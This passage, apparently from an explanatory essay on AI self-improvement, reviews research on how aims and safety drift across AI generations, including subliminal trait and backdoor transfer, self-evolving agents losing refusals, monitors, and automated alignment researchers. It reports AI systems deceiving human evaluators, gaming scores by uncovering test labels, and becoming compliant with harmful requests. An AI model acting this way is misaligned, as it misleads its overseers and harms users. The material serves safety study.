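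Harris models this process as an endlessly branching tree. Each program designs the next ones, and no branch returns to an earlier program. People can't choose what a program will design, but they decide how much computing power to give its descendants, and this determines the program's fitness.

Average fitness need not rise in this model. If each program designs only one successor, and each successor is worse than the last, people have nothing better to select.

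A program's long-term success depends on its lineage exponent, which is roughly the average rate at which its descendants multiply per generation. Suppose program A has a fitness of 2 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1.5. After ten generations, A's line has doubled and B's has grown about 38-fold. The Huxley-Gödel Machine similarly evaluates an agent by its descendants.

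Harris finds one condition that does make fitness rise, which he calls η-locking. Every program must have at least a fixed chance η of producing a locked copy, which can only produce exact copies of itself. These copies preserve each gain while other programs produce new variants. If fitness also has an upper limit, average fitness approaches the highest level the tree can reach. Without an upper limit, very unfit programs can keep appearing in large numbers. Even a high average offers little protection if a single bad program could cause a catastrophe.

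To study deception, Harris assumes that fitness is the sum of a program's real capability and its success at deceiving its human evaluators, and that the two evolve independently. Under η-locking with limited fitness, evolution then maximizes both. He suggests basing reproduction on automated tests instead of human judgement. Programs could still exploit flaws in the tests, but deceiving people would no longer bring them more descendants.

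This result applies only where deception gives programs an advantage. If evaluators caught and penalized deception often enough, honesty would be the most successful strategy, and by the same mathematics selection would favour honest programs. Automated tests also have a drawback, because people could select only for skills that a program can score. Research judgement, for example, has no reliable automated test.

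Harris's programs do not communicate, merge or learn from watching people. The tree therefore leaves out the exchange of modules that Müller and colleagues expect to make AI evolution so fast.

### How much faster directed change is

The comparison of Darwinian, Lamarckian and agent-directed adaptation by Lo and Zhao gives a sense of the possible difference in speed. In the simulations, individuals choose between two actions, and the chance that a particular one succeeds shifts from 40% to 60%. The population grows fastest if the share choosing that action matches its chance of success. At first, only one individual in 10,000 has the new best behaviour. Lo and Zhao counted how many generations it took to eliminate 99% of the growth lost through the mismatch:

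| Kind of adaptation | Average number of generations |
|---|---|
| Darwinian: selection among fixed behaviours | 145 |
| Lamarckian: each generation also learns 10% of the remaining difference and passes it on | 22 |
| Agent-directed, testing one variant per generation | 6.2 |
| Agent-directed, testing ten variants per generation | 3.9 |

Learning lets most of the population improve without waiting for the few well-adapted individuals to replace it. But it speeds up adaptation in the long run only if it closes at least about 8% of the gap in each generation. Slower learning helps poorly adapted individuals survive, so selection takes longer to replace them.

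The model probably exaggerates the benefit of directed change, because every variant an agent tries in it is an improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine's edits often made its agents worse.

Lo and Zhao also found that selection can correct a mistaken test, as long as selection acts on real outcomes and some individuals still have the right behaviour. The correction can be very slow. If the test leads agents towards 58% when the best figure is 60%, selection for the right behaviour is only about a hundredth as strong as it was against the original 40%. Small errors can therefore last much longer than large ones, though they do less harm in each generation.

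### When design stops being evolution

The Price equation also applies to a line of products that engineers completely redesign every year, so the fact that it applies to AI systems doesn't show that selection explains much about them.

The sizes of the two terms are a better guide. In the example with 100 systems, selection and repairs each change the trait's share by about five percentage points, so explaining the result requires both. If developers instead removed the trait from 90% of the carriers' offspring, selection would add 4.5 points and repairs would subtract 49. Calling this evolution would add very little to saying that developers had removed the trait.

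Boudry emphasizes who does the selecting. When people breed poodles to be fluffy, their preferences explain the result, and he thinks it adds nothing to say that poodle genes are manipulating people. This explanation works well for traits that people choose deliberately, but people can also select for traits they don't want. If users prefer answers that agree with them, developers who train on those preferences will produce models that flatter, even if nobody asked for flattery. Boudry notes that many historical breeders chose unconsciously, so a domesticated AI system can have traits its breeders never intended.

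Evolution is therefore most useful for explaining traits that people don't notice but that affect how often they copy a system. Better tools for reading a system's internals could reduce the number of these traits, because developers who found a trait's cause could change it before making more copies. Hendrycks suggests using neural networks to inspect other neural networks for this purpose. He does not think this inspection would be enough to ensure safety, because selection would also favour systems that could get past it.

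## Whether aims survive from one AI generation to the next

Selection can spread a harmful trait through a population of AI systems, but even a single line of systems with no competitors could drift from what its makers wanted. An AI system that builds its successor has to pass on its aims, meaning the outcomes it tends to pursue, as well as its abilities. Anthropic warns that today's rare cases of misalignment could compound over generations, becoming more common and harder to understand until people can no longer control the systems.

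Copying a model's weights preserves whatever aims they encode. The risk of losing those aims comes from training, which produces new weights that nobody can yet check against a written statement of the aims.

### How small faults add up

AI systems can lose their original aims over many generations, just as hidden flaws can build up over many rewrites. If each generation has a 99% chance of passing on its aims intact, and lost aims never come back, they have about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of surviving 100 generations. Checking can greatly improve these odds, depending on what kinds of faults it misses. The table uses the same 1% fault rate and assumes that repairs always work.

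| Checking in each generation | Chance that the aims are intact after 100 generations |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| Catches 50% of new faults, but never one it has missed before | 61% |
| Catches 90% of new faults, but never one it has missed before | 90% |
| Has a fresh 10% chance of catching any fault, old or new | 92% |
| Has a fresh 50% chance of catching any fault, old or new | 99% |

A weak check that has a new chance of catching a fault each time does slightly better than a strong check that always misses certain faults. An AI system that checks its own successor may well have this problem, because it could share the faults it is supposed to find.

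The checks also need a fixed standard. If each system compares its successor only with itself, differences too small to notice can add up to a large one over several generations. Developers can avoid this by keeping the early models and the original tests for comparison. But *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that self-improvement can also alter the safeguards, so a guarantee for one system needs to be checked again for the next.

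### Eigen's error threshold

In 1971, the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how accurate copying has to be for natural selection to preserve a genetic sequence. Suppose the sequence has L units, and each has a probability u of changing when the sequence reproduces. If the original multiplies σ times as fast as its mutants, it persists only if

**σ(1 − u)^L > 1, or roughly L < ln σ / u**

With a 1% error rate and a twofold advantage, selection can preserve a sequence of up to about 69 units. In a longer sequence, errors destroy the best version faster than selection can multiply it. An error rate of 0.1% raises the limit to about 690. Organisms with long genomes have enzymes that proofread and repair their DNA.

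Eigen's error threshold suggests that an AI system's aims need more accurate transmission if they have many essential parts than if they are simple. The comparison with genes is imperfect, because the threshold applies to a population in which the original outcompetes its mutants, whereas a laboratory may have just one line of successors. A faulty system might also sell better than a sound one. Accurate copying would then not be enough to preserve the original aims, and the outcome would depend on whether repair of the faults outweighs market selection for them, as in the Price equation.

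Unlike a molecule, developers can also keep an exact copy of an earlier generation. If they find a fault in its successor, they can discard the successor and start again from the copy, so there is no fixed error rate above which the aims must disappear.

Eigen's work raised a puzzle that applies fairly well to AI. A short genetic sequence can't encode a repair enzyme, but without the enzyme it can't grow long enough to encode one. Similarly, a developer who wants AI systems to check their successors first needs a trustworthy checker. People can break this circular dependency only while they can still do some of the checking themselves.

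### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Nobody can measure the fidelity of aims directly, so researchers plant a simple trait in one model and see whether it reaches the next. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a trait can spread through data that has nothing to do with it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

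1. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of numbers.
2. A filter removes any answer that contains anything else.
3. A student model learns to produce the remaining numbers, without seeing the instruction about cats.
4. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal, and sometimes it has acquired the preference for cats.

Someone reading the training data would find nothing wrong with it. Cloud and colleagues proved a result that partly explains why the trait still passes to the student. If teacher and student start from the same weights, a small enough step towards imitating the teacher on any data can't move the student away from the teacher's trait. The same weights handle both numbers and animals, so a change that brings the student closer to the teacher on numbers can also bring it closer on animals.

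The effect is fragile. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, students mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers, compared with 8.9% for the original model. When the researchers removed the standing instructions used in training, the figure fell to 12.9%. They had trained the students with LoRA, which trains a small adapter and leaves the original weights unchanged. Very small and very large adapters transmitted little, and the effect disappeared when all the weights were trained.

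*Subliminal Steering* (2026), which gives the teacher its trait in a different way, reports transfer without LoRA. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) may explain the disagreement. It reports that training all the weights typically transmits nothing, but that penalties that constrain the training can restore the effect. LoRA would then be one of several constraints that encourage it. More data also made the effect stronger, so developers can't assume it will vanish at larger scales.

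Researchers also disagree about whether the teacher and student models have to be related. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between the Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that teacher and student need not share their starting weights, training data, size or architecture. If transfer did require a common starting point, training a successor from scratch would prevent it, but the conflicting results make that unsafe to rely on.

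Preferences for animals are harmless, but other traits can spread in the same way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a student model that got better at counting letters by learning from a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated requests. The paper also reports that teachers passed on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger.

A student model can pick up another model's traits even when the student writes its own training text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge model's trait reached the student through the judge's scores alone, though the experiments detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model than the student. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal* (2026) found that misalignment could spread when a teacher only scored what the student wrote. An AI system that helps train its successor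 is likely to act as a judge, so it could pass on a fault without writing any training examples.

### Ten generations of an owl preference

In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), Vo, Nguyen and colleagues repeated the number experiment for ten generations. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to prefer owls. Each later generation was a fresh copy of the original model, trained only on its predecessor's numbers. When asked to choose an animal, the first fine-tuned model mentioned owls in every answer. Models trained directly on its numbers did so in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth generation did so in 21.1%. Before any fine-tuning, the original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

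The trait faded more slowly as the chain went on. From the first generation to the fifth, each kept about 86% of the previous one's rate of mentioning owls. At that pace, the tenth generation would have mentioned owls in only 14% of answers. A constant retention rate, such as 99% per generation, is therefore a useful illustration but possibly a poor forecast.

When Vo and colleagues removed the model's standing instructions, the tenth generation mentioned owls in none of 180 answers, but its activations still showed the trait on all 20 questions. The researchers then subtracted the original model's activations from those of a tenth-generation model and added the difference to the original. With the instructions still removed, this made the original mention owls in 18.9% of answers. A test of behaviour alone would have missed the trait in the tenth generation.

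Vo and colleagues built the internal test from models they knew to have the trait, an advantage that a real auditor would lack. The study also covers only one harmless trait in one small model. The researchers picked two of the three chains because most of the first model's answers passed the filter. In another chain, where few answers passed, the trait died out.

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tests whether repeated training can also make a trait stronger. The researchers gave models one of seven traits, such as flattery or contempt for humanity, and trained each generation on the previous one's writing. The traits mostly faded or stayed the same. A trait grew substantially in only 12 of the 270 runs that used documents, and growth usually made the writing less coherent. In one experiment, increasing the number of initial examples from 24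 to 26 turned growth into decay.

The exception was a method that kept training the same model to prefer its own recent answers. Traits grew reliably under this method, but mostly did not when each cycle restarted from the original model. Restarting is a simple safeguard, but it discards any useful skills the model's weights gained in earlier cycles.

### Agents that get worse as they update themselves

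Faults can also appear without anyone planting them. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent save strategies in its memory over three rounds of ordinary programming tasks. Its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share it completed successfully rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, although its weights had not changed. The experiment compared an agent with no memory to one with a great deal of coding advice, so it doesn't show which strategies made the agent less safe. In a separate test of models that trained on tasks they generated themselves, safety declined gradually over 200 steps.

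*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that update themselves with otherwise identical agents that don't. The agents worked as personal assistants for an imaginary user, with access to email, health records and finances. The updates raised the share of completed tasks from 35.7% to 47.2%, but the updated agents failed 43.9% of safety tests, while the others failed none. In one update, an agent changed a tool from hiding sensitive details by default to hiding them only on request.

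That contrast greatly overstates the usual risk, because Das and colleagues searched for cases in which only the updated agent failed. Across all the candidate tasks they tried, the updated agents failed 32% of the time and the others 24%. This difference is still much larger than chance would explain, and it is a fairer measure of the updates' effect.

A model can lose its safety training by learning from its own refusals. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, trained models on 20 harmful requests that the models initially handled safely. In each round, a model learned to answer without a cue the way it would have answered with one, and the updated model then taught the next round. With the word "Excellent" as the cue, compliance with a wider set of harmful requests rose from 26% to 94% for one model and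 from 31% to 97% for another.

Performance in mathematics and instruction-following held up, so a developer who tested only capability would have missed the problem. The figures come from the stage of training at which the models did worst on safety. Randomly chosen harmless requests didn't produce the effect, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues had to search for harmless requests that would. The experiment shows how badly repeated self-training can go, but it doesn't measure how often that would happen.

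In all three studies, the updates improved performance or left it intact while safety got worse. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) sensibly concludes that success on one task is evidence that an update is useful but does not justify reusing it everywhere.

### The double use of interpretability

The hidden owl preference is a good argument for AI systems that can understand AI systems. Behaviour depends on the situation, and nobody can test them all. A checker that examines a network's internals might find a trait that the tests never trigger, and a fast AI checker could examine far more of the network than people can. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a race between interpretability and the growing intelligence of models in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wanted interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

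Nate Soares, who predicted the sharp left turn, made the opposing case in 2023 in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*. He supported the research but thought a real understanding of how models work would also help people build more capable ones. He urged researchers to keep their findings private once they could significantly advance capabilities. The same year, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan argued for deciding case by case what to publish. They suggested publishing low-risk work widely and showing work that could boost capabilities to a few trusted people first.

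The evidence so far favours publishing interpretability research, since it has inspired a few designs such as H3 but has added little to capabilities compared with scale. Keeping methods secret would also prevent outside auditors from using them. But Soares's argument is about what happens if the research succeeds, so the small effect on capabilities so far doesn't refute it. A tool that could find and repair a successor's faults could probably also find what limits the successor's abilities.

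A company can also use such a tool privately, and publication rules don't limit private use. The effect then depends on how the company divides the tool's use between checking models and improving them.

### How well AI systems do alignment research

AI systems could also help by finding better ways to align their successors. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine Claude agents a problem that resembles people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. The agents had to train a strong model using only the judgements of a weak one. The score is the performance gap recovered:

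**(trained model − weak supervisor) / (strong model trained on correct answers − weak supervisor)**

If the weak supervisor is right 60% of the time and the strong model could reach 80%, a result of 70% recovers half the gap. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of it. The agents recovered 97% in five days for about $18,000.

The comparison overstates how well the agents did. They could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and some used this to discover the correct labels for test questions. None of the researchers had predicted how the agents would game the score. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems. But when Wen and colleagues tried another of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it gained only half a point, which was within the margin of error.

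A second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), tested agents on more practical work. The agents tried to reduce ten faults in small open models, including deception, flattery and inventing facts. For each fault, five agents spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods, trying them and sharing the results. Their best methods closed part of the gap to a perfect score, from 26% for flattery to 96% for exploiting flaws in a goal. The methods also helped on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

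The agents beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven faults that the researchers made proposals for. But the researchers had at most eight hours for each idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The study is therefore better evidence that agents can search quickly than that they have better ideas. A monitor detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method hoping for a lucky score.

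One experiment came close to an AI system aligning its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. With only about 2,400 examples, the trained model closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and the score came from the same kind of audit that Sonnet 5 was trying to improve results on. A good score therefore doesn't rule out faults that the audit doesn't test for.

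Both studies gave the agents a score to improve, so neither shows how well AI systems judge which research is worth doing. Anthropic tested this by having a judge compare models' suggested next steps with those researchers took in real sessions, and the results were mixed. When the researcher had taken a detour, newer models did better than older ones, and the judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestions 64% of the time. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The test covered AI research in general, not safety work specifically.

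### Whether checking keeps pace with building

Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to move from carrying out ideas to designing good tests. That would leave people with work that AI systems still do badly. METR had models design evaluations and found none of the evaluations useful. Chen and colleagues add that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took about 30 minutes to train. But some serious faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and a faster researcher can't shorten the tests for those faults much.

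Suppose a new AI generation takes one month to build and two months to check thoroughly. By the time the developer finds a fault, the faulty system may have helped build two more generations. If the developer waits for each check before starting the next generation, each cycle takes three months and progress is a third as fast. A developer with close competitors has a strong reason not to wait. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

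The problem is smallest for large new models, which take months to train and leave time for a long audit. It is worst for agents that edit their own memory and tools, because they can make many changes in a day. Das and colleagues tested a quick monitor that reads such agents' reasoning before they act. It stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of failures caused by changes to instructions or memory, but only 55% of those caused by changes to tools, where the reasoning could look harmless while the fault was in the code. Agents could quarantine new tools until a slower check finished, but they would have to work without their latest improvements in the meantime.
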